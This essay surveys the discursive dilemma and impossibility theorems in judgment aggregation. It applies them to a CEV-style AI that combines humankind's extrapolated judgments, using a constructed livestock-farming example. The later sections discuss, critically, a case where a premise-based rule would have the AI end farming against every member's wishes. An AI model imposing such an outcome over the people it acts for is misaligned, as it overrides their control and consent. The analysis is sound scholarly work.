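# The Discursive Dilemma: Inconsistent Collective Judgments When an AI Follows Many People's Idealized Values

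## What is the discursive dilemma, and how does it bear on extrapolated values?

The discursive dilemma is that when a group votes on logically connected questions, the majority's answers can contradict one another even though each voter's own answers are consistent. Legal scholars noticed it in courts with more than one judge, and the usual illustration is still the contract case that Kornhauser and Sager (1993) made famous in *The One and the Many*.

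A plaintiff sues a defendant for breach of contract. Three judges have to decide whether the two had a valid contract and whether the defendant's conduct breached it. The law makes the defendant liable if both answers are yes, and not otherwise. Suppose the judges come to these views:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
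| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

No judge has made a mistake in logic. Judge 1 finds a contract but no breach, Judge 2 finds conduct that would have breached a valid contract but no valid contract, and both rightly conclude that the defendant is not liable. But the majority judgments in the bottom row are inconsistent under the law. The court holds, by two votes to one each time, that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable. Judges 1 and 3 form the majority on the contract, Judges 2 and 3 form the majority on the breach, and only Judge 3 belongs to both.

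The court can still give a verdict, but it must decide which votes count. In a premise-based procedure, the group votes on the reasons and derives the conclusion logically from the results, so this defendant loses. In a conclusion-based procedure, the group votes only on the conclusion, so this defendant wins. Kornhauser and Sager thought that neither procedure was always better, and proposed that judges who face the problem hold a "metavote" on which one to use.

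### Judgment, agenda, consistency, responsiveness

In this literature, a judgment is a yes-or-no view on a proposition. List and Pettit (2002), whose *Aggregating sets of judgments* began the formal study of the problem, distinguish judgments from degrees of belief and from rankings of options. A judgment can be about a probability, such as that rain is 70 per cent likely, but a person still either accepts that proposition or does not.

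The agenda is the set of connected propositions, with their negations, that the group must judge. In the contract case it has eight members: that the contract was valid, that the defendant breached it, that the defendant is liable, that the defendant is liable if and only if the contract was valid and the defendant breached it, and the negation of each. A set of judgments is consistent if all the propositions in it can be true together, even if all of them are in fact false.

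A group is responsive when its view on each question follows its members' views on that question. The bottom row of the table is fully responsive, since every entry matches what most judges think, but it is inconsistent. According to List and Pettit, a group can either respond to its members on every question and risk contradiction, or secure consistency and be ready to overrule a majority on some question. A group that overrules a majority must also choose on which question to do so. The premise-based procedure overrules the majority on liability, but a court could instead keep the verdict of "not liable" and overrule the majority on the contract or on the breach.

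### From courts to groups in general

The idea developed over several years. In *Unpacking the Court*, Kornhauser and Sager (1986) distinguished pooling preferences from pooling judgments, a distinction on which the later work depends. Three children who vote on whether to see a film or play miniature golf are expressing preferences, and none of them is wrong because they disagree. Three stewards who vote on whether one jockey improperly cut off another are making judgments, so if they disagree, at least one of them is mistaken. Kornhauser and Sager were also optimistic about courts, arguing that if each judge decides consistently from case to case, the court will too.

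Later writers often credit that article with the paradox, as does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*. Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, instead traces the paradox to an article that Kornhauser published alone in 1992, with the contract case following in 1993. The optimism of the 1986 article supports this account. The Stanford Encyclopedia also mentions earlier appearances of the paradox in the work of the French mathematician Poisson in 1837 and the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921. It notes the similarity to Condorcet's 1785 discovery that majorities can prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x.

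Kornhauser and Sager called their problem the "doctrinal paradox", after the legal doctrine that connects the issues to the verdict. The philosopher Philip Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, preferred "discursive" because the problem can arise without a shared doctrine, in any group that bases its judgments on reasons, and "dilemma" because the group faces a hard choice, not a strict paradox. In one of his examples, the workers who own a company agree to install a time clock if it would raise productivity or if it would reassure everyone that the others are pulling their weight. One worker believes it would raise productivity, another believes it would reassure everyone, and the last believes neither. A majority rejects each reason, yet a majority wants the clock. So the dilemma can arise when any one reason is enough for the conclusion, as well as when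 the conclusion needs all of them.

Nor does it depend on there being three voters. Take a group of any size, with a conclusion that holds exactly if two premises do. A consistent member has four positions to choose from. Let *a* be the share who accept both premises and therefore the conclusion, *b* the share who accept only the first premise, *c* the share who accept only the second, and *d* the share who accept neither. The majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion whenever

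*a* + *b* > ½, *a* + *c* > ½ and *a* < ½.

In the contract case, *a*, *b* and *c* are each one third, so two thirds accept each premise and one third accept the conclusion. Adding the first two inequalities gives 2*a* + *b* + *c* > 1, and since *a* + *b* + *c* cannot exceed 1, *a* must be above zero. So with two premises, the dilemma can arise only if somebody accepts the conclusion.

With three premises, a majority can accept each one even when nobody accepts the conclusion. List and Pettit imagine three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should do so if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different premise and accepts the other two, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise passes by two votes to one, so a premise-based procedure would commit them to the sacrifice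 anyway.

Kornhauser and Sager saw the paradox as a clash between two methods of reaching a verdict. List and Pettit restated it by treating the legal rule, which all three judges accept, as one more proposition on the agenda. They located the problem in the resulting set of majority judgments, which affirms the contract, the breach, and the rule but denies liability. Together, these judgments are contradictory whichever of them we call premises. List and Pettit then asked whether some rule other than majority voting would do better, and proved that no rule meeting a few modest conditions does.

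Mongin thinks this restatement loses something. A legal doctrine may be a command that binds the judges, in which case it is odd to have them vote on it as they do on the facts. This objection is strong for courts but much weaker for a group with no outside authority over it, where the only link between reasons and conclusions is the one the members themselves accept.

### Extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a way to put this kind of question to an enormous group. It asks what a superintelligent AI should be built to do if its makers could give it any aim. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but in an obvious sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. An extrapolated volition corrects for missing reflection as well as missing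 facts. It is what a person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to who they wish to be, and had grown up further together with other people. The AI would work this out for many people and act where the results agree. Yudkowsky intended this as a starting point, which humankind's extrapolated wishes could then revise or replace.

The people whose volitions the AI extrapolates and combines make up the extrapolation base. Yudkowsky's base is humankind, partly because programmers have no claim to a larger vote than anyone else, and partly because a narrower choice would give people a reason to fight over the AI. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later entry in an online reference work, settles on everyone now alive. It also considers whether to include other mammals. One argument it gives against doing so is that if humans would come to care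 about animals after enough thought, their extrapolated volitions will protect animals anyway, and if they would not, building in that protection from the start may be a mistake.

Yudkowsky defines "coherence", as used in the name of the proposal, as strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions that are clear and predictable on the point and meet no strong opposition. The term is easy to misread because, in everyday speech, a coherent set of views is one that fits together, which is close to consistency. In a note that appears on the Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page, Yudkowsky explains that the word does not imply that anyone's extrapolated volition is coherent, only that the AI should act on the parts that are.

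Consistency and coherence are different properties. Suppose half of a population answers yes to every question on an agenda, the other half answers no to every question, and both sets of answers are consistent. There is no coherence, but the group's view will be consistent whichever half prevails. In the contract case, a clear majority agrees on each question, yet the group's view is inconsistent. Yudkowsky's word for self-contradiction, "muddle", applies to a single person, such as one who would want a banana only as long as he had none. None of the three judges is muddled, and the contradiction appears only when their votes are added up.

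### A running example

The following case is constructed. No survey stands behind its numbers, and nobody knows how extrapolated people would really divide. Suppose that an AI must find out what a large base thinks about these propositions:

- *p*: animal suffering is weighty enough to limit what people may do.
- *q*: a common authority may enforce such limits on those who disagree.
- *r*: the AI should end livestock farming.

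Everyone in the base agrees that *r* holds exactly if *p* and *q* both do. That is a simplification, since real people might think that farming should end by slower means, or that it could continue without the suffering. The base divides into equal thirds:

| | *p* (suffering weighty enough) | *q* (enforcement permissible) | *r* (end livestock farming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | yes | yes | yes |
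| Second third | yes | no | no |
| Last third | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The second third care a great deal about animals but think that nobody may force such a view on people who reject it. The last third accept enforcing moral limits of this kind when there is good reason to, but do not think animal suffering is reason enough. A person could hold either position after a good deal of reflection. But together the three groups' views produce the same inconsistency as the judges' views. An AI that followed the majority on every question would accept that animal suffering is weighty enough, that enforcement is permissible, that these two together mean it should end livestock farming, and that it should not end livestock farming.

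One might answer that the AI needs only the last column. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager 2004) describes a case where that is clearly right. Two of three friends want to eat at a bistro and the other wants ribs. Most of them think the quality of the food should settle the matter, and most think the rib restaurant has the better food. That is no reason to make them all eat ribs, because they are pooling preferences and the group doesn't need to judge anyone's reasons.

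Livestock farming is harder to treat that way, because the reasons carry over to other decisions. If animal suffering justifies limiting what people may do, that also affects fishing and experiments on animals, and whether a common authority may enforce such limits matters for many issues besides animals. List and Pettit point out that a group can get into the dilemma through a series of separate votes. In their example, a political party promises lower taxes in January and higher defence spending in June, then has to decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere. An AI that acted for humankind over many years would face the same problem, but it would have to make each new decision consistent with far more earlier ones.

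It is debatable how far the comparison with courts and parties extends. Mongin considers it speculative to apply the dilemma even to a whole political society. Humankind is much larger, and nobody has appointed it to answer questions jointly or to give its reasons. The question arises because the AI would have to derive one course of action from all those people's views.

The running example also differs in kind from the contract case. Evidence and law can show that a judge is wrong about whether two people signed a valid agreement, but *p* and *q* are evaluative claims about how much something matters and what people may do to one another. Some would say that such views are preferences underneath, which would make the base more like the three friends than the three judges. Kornhauser and Sager considered this objection in 1986 and found it odd as an account of moral argument. Someone who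 holds that every human life has deep and equal value does not think that a person who denies this merely has other tastes. They added that even if people choose their basic values without reasons, what follows from those values remains a matter of judgment. A member of the base may have picked *p* and *q* on no grounds, but after accepting them and the link to *r*, that member cannot reject *r* without contradiction.

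## Why does no better voting rule remove the conflict?

Majority voting produced contradictions in the contract and livestock cases, and requiring a larger majority does not solve the problem. In the livestock case, two thirds of the base accept *p*, two thirds accept *q*, and two thirds reject *r*, so a two-thirds rule leads to the same contradiction as a simple majority. A three-quarters rule avoids the contradiction, but only because the base then has no collective view on any of the three questions, and the AI learns nothing about whether to end livestock farming.

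One could go on testing rules like this for a long time, but the theorem of List and Pettit makes that unnecessary.

### What the theorem asks of a rule

Their theorem concerns a group of two or more people and an agenda that contains at least *p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*", and the negations of these. Each member arrives with a set of judgments that is complete, consistent and deductively closed. Completeness means taking a side on every question. Deductive closure means that anyone who accepts some propositions also accepts whatever else on the agenda follows from them. The group's own set of judgments must have the same three properties, and the rule that produces it must meet three conditions:

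- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of such individual views, however the members happen to divide.
- Anonymity: if two members trade their views, the result stays the same.
- Systematicity: the group's view on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and a pattern of support that carries one proposition carries any other.

List and Pettit define consistency weakly, as never accepting both a proposition and its negation. A group could meet that condition while accepting *p*, "if *p* then *q*" and not-*q*. Deductive closure rules this out because it requires the group to accept *q* as well, which contradicts not-*q*. Together, the two conditions ensure full logical consistency.

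The conditions are called minimal because so many rules meet them, including simple majority voting, two-thirds voting, unanimity, and even adopting whatever the minority thinks. All of these rules fail the requirements on the output. The requirements on individual members are much stricter, since few people have complete and consistent views on anything complicated. But this makes the theorem stronger, because a rule that fails when everyone's views are complete and consistent will also fail when it has to accept other views as well.

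Anonymity is easy to accept for an extrapolated base, given Yudkowsky's view that the programmers have no claim to a larger vote than anyone else. Systematicity is harder to accept, as List and Pettit admit. It rules out, for instance, requiring broader agreement to accept that a common authority may use force than to accept that animals suffer.

### The proof

Systematicity means that whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on which people accept it, and in the same way for every proposition. Anonymity means that it doesn't matter who those people are. So acceptance depends only on the number of supporters, and if two propositions have the same number, the group accepts both or neither.

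The livestock case divides the members in a way that makes this impossible. Each of *p*, *q* and not-*r* has the support of exactly two thirds, so the base must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because *p* and *q* together require *r*. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept their opposites, not-*p*, not-*q* and *r*, which is also a contradiction. The argument doesn't depend on a particular threshold, so it applies to any rule that decides by the number of supporters and uses the same count for every question.

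The livestock case needs a base that divides into equal thirds. The general proof, which is List's, works for any number of members. He numbers them and gives them these views:

| Member | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* | not (*p* and *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 4, 6, 8 and so on | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 5, 7, 9 and so on | no | no | no | yes |

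Members 1 to 3 are the three judges in a different order. Members then join in pairs, one accepting both premises and one accepting neither, so each pair adds one supporter each to *p*, *q* and "not both". The three counts therefore stay equal in any group with an odd number of members. In a group of 101, each has 51 supporters, so majorities support all three and the group's judgments are inconsistent, just as the livestock base's were. Only two of the 101 members accept one premise and reject the other.

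When the group has an even number of members, the last member has no partner, and "*p* and *q*" ties with its negation, 50 to 50 in a group of 100. The group must then accept both or neither, but completeness rules out accepting neither and consistency rules out accepting both. Even groups of six or more don't need a tie to produce the conflict. If we start with two copies of each judge instead of one and add opposed pairs as before, the three counts are again equal and above half.

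### Dropping the equal standard

Since systematicity is the doubtful condition, one might weaken it to independence, which requires the group's view on a proposition to depend only on the members' views on that proposition but lets the standard differ between propositions. One might also drop anonymity and let some members count for more than others. In exchange, it seems fair to require that the group accept any proposition that every member accepts.

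Dietrich and List (2007), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, proved that on agendas with enough logical connections, only dictatorship meets universal domain, independence and respect for unanimity while always giving a complete and consistent result. Under dictatorship, the group's judgments are those of one particular member, whatever anybody else thinks. Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman found the same result independently, and showed that for groups of three or more, the connections are necessary as well as sufficient for it to hold.

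A "dictator" in this technical sense need not have any power or even know about the arrangement, and the theorem does not specify who it is. But an AI that used such a rule would act on one person's extrapolated judgments and ignore those of billions of others.

Respect for unanimity is a very modest requirement. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, apply the theorem to vague words such as "bald", where the "members" are different ways of drawing the line. They point out that the rule need only follow the members when they agree on every question, since independence then makes it follow them whenever they agree on any one question. On rich enough agendas, dropping the requirement adds only rules that always give the same answers, no matter what the members think. For an AI, that would mean that its makers had written in the answers themselves.

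The proof uses independence, which makes the group's view of a proposition depend only on which members accept it. We can therefore call a coalition of members "winning" on a proposition if the group accepts the proposition whenever exactly those members do.

Suppose that some coalition wins on *p*, and that *p* implies *q* once we add certain background propositions. Suppose also that the coalition accepts *p* and *q*, everyone else rejects both, and all the members accept the background. The group then accepts the background and *p*, so to be consistent it must accept *q*, which only the coalition supports. The coalition therefore wins on *q* as well. If steps of this kind link every proposition on the agenda to every other, a coalition that wins on one proposition wins on all of them, so the rule must apply the same standard to every proposition, which we had tried to avoid.

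When two winning coalitions overlap, the members they share must also form a winning coalition if the group's judgments are to be consistent. In the contract case under majority voting, Judges 1 and 3 form the majority that finds a contract, and Judges 2 and 3 form the majority that finds a breach. A consistent court must then find the defendant liable, but only Judge 3 supports that verdict, so Judge 3 alone would have to be a winning coalition.

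Taking overlaps can produce smaller and smaller winning coalitions, but never an empty one, because a proposition that everyone rejects cannot pass. In a finite group the process therefore ends with a smallest winning coalition, contained in all the others. Any member of it belongs to every winning coalition. Whenever the group divides over a proposition, completeness requires one side to win, and it must be the side this member is on, which makes this member the dictator.

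### Which agendas are rich enough

List and colleagues state the two conditions on the agenda as follows. One proposition conditionally entails another if the first, together with other propositions on the agenda, implies the second, and those other propositions are compatible with the first being true and also with the second being false. An agenda is path-connected if a chain of conditional entailments leads from any proposition on it to any other, excluding those that logic alone makes true or false. It is pair-negatable if it contains a minimal contradiction (an inconsistent set that becomes consistent when any member is removed) that also becomes consistent when some two of its members are negated.

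The livestock agenda of *p*, *q* and *r* is pair-negatable but not path-connected. Given *q*, *p* entails *r*, and given not-*r*, *p* entails not-*q*. Chains of entailment therefore lead from acceptances to other acceptances and to rejections. No chain leads from a rejection to an acceptance, because learning that *p* is false never helps to establish *q* or *r*. Dietrich and List's example, an agenda of "carbon dioxide emissions are above a certain threshold", "if they are, there will be global warming" and "there will be global warming", also lacks such a chain.

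On the agenda of the running example, rules other than dictatorship can respect unanimity and always give a consistent answer on *p*, *q* and "*p* and *q*". According to *Classification aggregation* (Filmus, 2026), the rules that do so are those that give each member of some fixed subgroup a veto. The group accepts any of the three propositions only if everyone in the subgroup does, and otherwise accepts its negation. If the subgroup is the whole group, the rule also satisfies anonymity. In the contract case, Judge 2 would then veto the contract and Judge 1 the breach, so the court would find no contract, no breach and no liability.

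That is consistent but unattractive, because a single person who thought animal suffering too slight to limit what people may do would settle the question for humankind. The rule also breaks down if the base must judge one more proposition, *s*, that at least one of *p* and *q* is true. In the livestock case everybody accepts *s*, the second third because of *p* and the last third because of *q*. Respect for unanimity then requires the base to accept *s*, but the vetoes make it reject both *p* and *q*, which is inconsistent. With *s* on the agenda, not-*p* conditionally entails *q*, which supplies the missing chains and leaves dictatorships as the only possible rules.

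Pair-negatability excludes a stranger kind of rule. *Applying Fourier Analysis to Judgment Aggregation* (2018) points out that the agenda of *p*, *q* and "exactly one of *p* and *q* is true" fails this condition. For this agenda, Dietrich and List describe a rule that chooses an odd number of members and accepts a proposition if an odd number of them accept it. With three members, a proposition passes with one or three supporters but fails with two. The results are always consistent and respect unanimity, but the rule is unappealing because an extra supporter can make a proposition fail.

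Designers can partly control how rich an AI's agenda is. But *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs* (2023) proves that any agenda, other than a trivially small one, meets both conditions if it includes all the logical combinations of its members. An AI has this kind of agenda if it can ask whether two things are both true, or whether at least one of them is, and looks to the base for an answer each time. It would be hard for an AI to run anything for long without asking such questions.

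Humankind has only one set of extrapolated judgments, but one reason to want a rule that works for every possible set is that the AI's makers have to choose the rule before anyone knows how those judgments divide. List, Egré and Dietrich also prove a version of their result for one fixed set of individual views. They assume that the agenda includes conjunctions, that the group's judgments are consistent and deductively closed, and that propositions with exactly the same supporters get the same verdict. The group then accepts exactly the propositions that one particular subgroup of its members unanimously accepts. If the group's judgments must also be complete, they match the complete judgments of at least one member.

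This is milder than dictatorship, because nobody has to choose the member in advance, and the member could be someone in the middle of the range of opinion. But in the livestock case, the base ends up with the whole view of one of the thirds. Adopting the first third's view overrules two thirds of the members on *r*, adopting the second third's overrules two thirds on *q*, and adopting the last third's overrules two thirds on *p*.

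### Arrow's theorem as a special case

Dietrich and List argue that the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem about rankings follows from their theorem about judgment aggregation, rather than the reverse.

To see this, treat a ranking as a set of judgments of the form "x is better than y". Someone who ranks x above y and y above z accepts "x is better than y", "y is better than z" and "x is better than z". The logic of "better than" supplies the connections between these propositions. With three options, a short chain leads from a claim to its opposite:

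1. "x is better than y", given "y is better than z", entails "x is better than z".
2. "x is better than z", given "y is better than x", entails "y is better than z".
3. "y is better than z", given "z is better than x", entails "y is better than x".

Similar chains connect all the other pairs, so the agenda is path-connected. It is also pair-negatable, because the judgments that x beats y, y beats z and z beats x are jointly inconsistent, but reversing the first two gives a consistent ranking with z first, y second and x last. Condorcet's majority cycles are thus a discursive dilemma in which the judgments are about which option is better.

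The conditions carry over as well. Independence becomes Arrow's demand that the group's ranking of x and y depend only on how the members rank x and y. Respect for unanimity becomes the weak Pareto principle, that if everyone prefers x to y, so does the group. What comes out is Arrow's conclusion, that with three or more options only a dictatorship meets these conditions and always produces a full ranking. (The match is exact for people who are never indifferent between two options. If ties are allowed, the judgment theorem gives a slightly weaker version.)

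The conflict remains even if the members of the base are only pooling preferences, at least when there are three or more options and the group's ranking has to be built up pair by pair. One might object that preferring x to y means wanting x more, which is different from believing that x is better. Dietrich and List reply that the propositions could be about what the group should prefer, and the mathematics is the same whether members desire those propositions or believe them.

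Softer judgments don't reliably remove the conflict either. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (Nagai and Ono, 2026) considers groups that never judge that something is true, only that it must be or may be. It builds agendas by repeatedly applying "necessarily" or "possibly" to a single proposition. For certain arrangements of possible worlds, it finds that only dictatorships satisfy both unanimity and equal treatment of a proposition and its negation. These agendas are very artificial, and the result doesn't cover every set of "must" and "may" questions, but it does show that leaving plain facts off the agenda is not enough by itself.

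### Questions with numerical answers

The extrapolated base would also have quantities to settle, such as how much to spend on ending livestock farming. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, extend the impossibility to such questions. In their example, three experts forecast a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. All of them know that GDP is productivity times employment, and each expert's figures obey the formula:

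| | Productivity (euros per worker) | Employment (workers) | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

The median is the numerical counterpart of majority voting because, for an odd number of people, it is the only value that a majority thinks is not too high and a majority thinks is not too low. Here the median productivity and employment imply a GDP of 2,756 billion, but the median GDP is 2,900 billion. Averages are also inconsistent, since average productivity and employment imply a GDP of 3,090 billion, while the average GDP is about 3,016 billion.

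The theorem applies to any problem in which three or more quantities constrain one another in a way that can't be reduced to constraints between pairs. For such problems, no rule can accept every consistent set of individual estimates, always produce a consistent result, treat people equally, and meet three further conditions. The first is independence, meaning that the group's estimate of each quantity depends only on people's estimates of that quantity. The second is a kind of neutrality, meaning that when a group is split between two complete sets of estimates, the rule doesn't favour either set for its content. The third is that if someone switches to the group's current estimates, those estimates don't change.

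Averaging violates the last of these. If half the members say 10 and half say 20, the average is 15, and if somebody then moves from 10 to the group's answer of 15, the average goes up. This doesn't seem a serious fault, and Dietrich and List themselves ask why it should rule averaging out. Averaging also stays consistent under some constraints. The GDP example depends on multiplication, and if the experts were adding two figures instead, the average of the totals would always equal the total of the averages. So the theorem is less damaging to averaging than to medians.

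Their main defence of independence and of the last condition is that people could otherwise gain by misreporting their views. For example, an expert who thinks the others' estimates are too low can raise the average by exaggerating. They prove that any rule safe from such manipulation must satisfy both conditions. Manipulation is a serious concern for committees, but less so for an AI that works out people's volitions for itself, since nobody submits a ballot they could falsify.

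### Rules that are almost always consistent

All these theorems are about rules that never fail. A rule that contradicted itself for one in a billion possible combinations of views would be good enough for most purposes, and one might hope that it could be far more democratic than a rule that never fails.

In *Approximate Polymorphisms of Predicates*, Alekseev and Filmus (2025) proved a limit on what we can gain by tolerating rare inconsistencies in answers to yes-or-no questions. They assume that each member draws a position at random, independently of the others, from a distribution that gives every consistent position some chance. If a rule that decides each question separately gives a consistent result with high enough probability, it nearly always agrees with some rule that is always consistent. The probability required depends on the questions, the distribution and how close an agreement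 we want, but not on the size of the group.

Whether a nearly consistent rule must be nearly dictatorial therefore depends on which rules are perfectly consistent. For rankings of three or more options, Filmus credits Elchanan Mossel with showing in 2012 that a nearly consistent rule is close to either a dictatorship or a rule that ignores the members. Filmus proves the same for classification, where a group sorts objects into categories one object at a time and may not leave a category empty, as when a committee assigns staff to jobs that each need at least one person. For *p*, *q* and "*p* and *q*", the perfectly consistent rules are those with vetoes and some that fix certain answers in advance, so a nearly consistent rule will be close to one of these.

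Filmus gives an example of the exception for rules that nearly ignore the members: a rule that follows the members when they are unanimous and otherwise returns a fixed answer. In a large group with independent views, unanimity almost never happens, so the rule is almost always consistent but almost never reflects the members' views. Majority voting can also give nearly constant results when most members agree. If nine tenths of people are likely to accept both *p* and *q*, the majority will almost always accept them, and the results will look just like those of a rule that always answers "yes". How often majority voting is inconsistent therefore depends heavily on how evenly opinion divides.

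These results are also weaker in practice than they seem. For yes-or-no questions in general, the existing proof applies only when the chance of inconsistency is extremely small, so it doesn't show that a rule that gives inconsistent judgments one time in a thousand must be close to a perfectly consistent rule. The results assume that people form their views independently, which extrapolated people would not do, since on Yudkowsky's proposal they have grown up further together.

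### What a rule can give up

On an agenda with enough connections, any rule for combining yes-or-no judgments has to drop at least one of these conditions:

- Universal domain, by relying on people's views not to divide in the ways that cause trouble.
- Anonymity, and with it any say for all members but one if the rule keeps everything else on this list.
- Independence, and therefore systematicity, by letting the votes on some questions decide the answers to others.
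- Respect for unanimity, which in practice means fixing the answers beforehand.
- Completeness, by leaving some questions unanswered.
- Consistency or deductive closure, which List and Pettit think would leave a group with judgments too irrational to guide what it does.

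## How do the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures differ?

The two procedures that courts already use avoid contradiction by giving up different conditions. The premise-based procedure gives up independence, because the votes on the reasons settle the conclusion. The conclusion-based procedure gives up completeness, because the group takes no side on the reasons. In the livestock case, they would have an AI do opposite things:

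| Procedure | *p* (suffering weighty enough) | *q* (enforcement permissible) | *r* (end livestock farming) | Votes that make no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | yes | yes | yes | everyone's votes on *r* |
| Conclusion-based | no view | no view | no | everyone's votes on *p* and *q* |

Of the three groups in the base, the reformers accept both premises, the non-enforcers accept only *p*, and the sceptics accept only *q*.

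Under the premise-based procedure, the non-enforcers help to pass *p* and the sceptics help to pass *q*, and together those votes produce a ban that both groups oppose. Under the conclusion-based procedure, farming continues, as both groups want. But the base then has no view on whether animal suffering is weighty enough to limit what people may do, although two thirds of its members think it is. Dietrich (2012) points out in *Judgment Aggregation and the Discursive Dilemma* that a group that has voted on the conclusion can still adopt views on the reasons afterwards, as long as those views are consistent with the conclusion. Here the base would have to reject *p* or *q*, and the vote on *r* doesn't indicate which.

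The premise-based procedure can block action that every member supports. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List (2006) imagines a legislature deciding whether to protect a natural habitat, where any one good reason would be enough. One legislator accepts only the scientific reason, another only the religious reason, and another only the economic reason. All three want to protect the habitat, but they reject each reason by two votes to one, so a premise-based procedure would leave it unprotected.

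### Reasons that people can contest

Pettit's argument for the premise-based procedure starts from the republican tradition, which holds that people are free when nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their lives. A state has to tax and punish, so Pettit asks how to keep its power from being arbitrary. Part of his answer is that people must be able to learn the reasons for its decisions, dispute them and get a fair hearing. An AI that could close every livestock farm would have at least as much power as a state.

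Suppose the AI closes the farms after a premise-based vote, and a farmer asks why. The AI can answer that animal suffering is weighty enough to limit what people may do and that a common authority may enforce such limits. The farmer can dispute either claim. Now suppose the base votes only on the conclusion, and a campaigner asks why farming continues. The AI can tell her that two thirds of the base oppose a ban, but it can't give her a collective reason to dispute, because a majority accepts each premise for a ban.

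Pettit calls a group "conversable" if others can reason with it as they would with a person. He imagines himself as a committee of three selves deciding whether to buy a Volvo. His economic self wants a car but thinks a Volvo is too expensive, his ecological self would rather have no car but thinks a Volvo is the best kind, and his social self wants a car and thinks it should be a Volvo. If the selves voted directly on whether to buy a Volvo, he would not buy one. Yet anyone who questioned him would find that he thought a car was desirable and a Volvo was the most desirable car, and would wonder whether he had a mind.

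Lawyers can read the separate opinions of the judges on a court, but Pettit argues that questioning a group's members instead of the group is often impractical, because the group outlasts its members and often has too many of them to question. He adds that a group builds up a record of judgments even if it doesn't care why its members vote as they do. Like the party that promised lower taxes and higher defence spending, it will eventually face a decision on which its past judgments bear, and it must then follow them or withdraw some of them.

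This is a good argument for wanting the base to have reasons, but a weaker one for voting on the reasons first. The base could keep farming legal, reject *q*, and explain that animals matter but nobody may enforce that view. The campaigner could dispute that explanation as easily as the farmer could dispute the case for a ban. Pettit allows a group to keep a conclusion and revise a premise. His more specific argument for premises is that a vote on the conclusion depends both on which reasons have majority support and on how far those majorities overlap, and he thinks only the reasons are a proper subject of dispute. But the majorities in the livestock case overlap so little because two thirds of the base have what they consider a decisive objection to the ban, and that seems relevant to whether an AI should impose it on them.

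Pettit also concedes that the approach may not be feasible for a whole electorate, because large populations rarely agree on which considerations should decide a question. It would be even harder to use for all of humankind. An AI could collect and combine everyone's views, but that would not make people agree on which considerations matter.

Pettit considers a counterexample from Kornhauser and Sager. A prisoner deserves a retrial if the first court used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and a third accepts neither. Two of the three judges think the prisoner deserves a retrial, but each ground fails by two to one, so voting on the grounds would deny it. Pettit agrees that this result is implausible and suggests that the judges could revise one of their votes on the grounds, reject a ground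 only by unanimous vote, or treat "there was inadmissible evidence or a forced confession" as a single question. These remedies would work, but voting on the single question is the same as voting on the conclusion, and with the other two the judges use their view of the conclusion to decide when to trust the premises.

### Overriding a unanimous "no"

The case of the three workers and the safety device is harder for the premise-based procedure, because it commits them to a sacrifice that all three oppose. The same could happen with livestock. So far, everyone in the base has accepted the link, that *r* holds exactly if *p* and *q* do. Suppose instead that the reformers doubt it, because they think farmers could learn to keep animals without making them suffer:

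| | *p* | *q* | Link | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformers | yes | yes | no | no |
| Non-enforcers | yes | no | yes | no |
| Sceptics | no | yes | yes | no |
| Premise-based result | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Nobody in the base now wants the AI to end livestock farming, but if the base votes on *p*, *q* and the link, the AI will end it.

The gap between the two procedures can grow as premises are added. If a conclusion needs ten premises and the base divides into ten equal groups, each doubting a different one, every premise has 90 per cent support and the conclusion has none. Complicated decisions often depend on ten or more assumptions, so strong support for each assumption is poor evidence that anyone supports the decision.

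A defender of the premise-based procedure could say that each person opposes the ban because they doubt a premise that most others accept. If the majority is right about each premise, then the ban is right and everyone's opposition to it is mistaken. This argument may be persuasive when the premises are factual, though it depends on how reliable people's judgments are, which the next section discusses. It is much harder to accept when the premises are about what matters. An AI following the procedure would end farming on behalf of everyone alive and against the wishes of all of them, which is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's idea that it should act where their extrapolated volitions agree.

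Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, describes a theorem he and Franz Dietrich published in 2010 that shows when this problem is unavoidable. They require independence only for the premises, but require the group to respect unanimity on every proposition, including the conclusion. If the premises meet the two conditions from the last section, path-connectedness and pair-negatability, one member must dictate the group's judgments on the premises. The chains of entailment that connect the premises may run through the conclusion. If the group had to respect unanimity only on the premises, majority voting on logically independent premises would meet both requirements.

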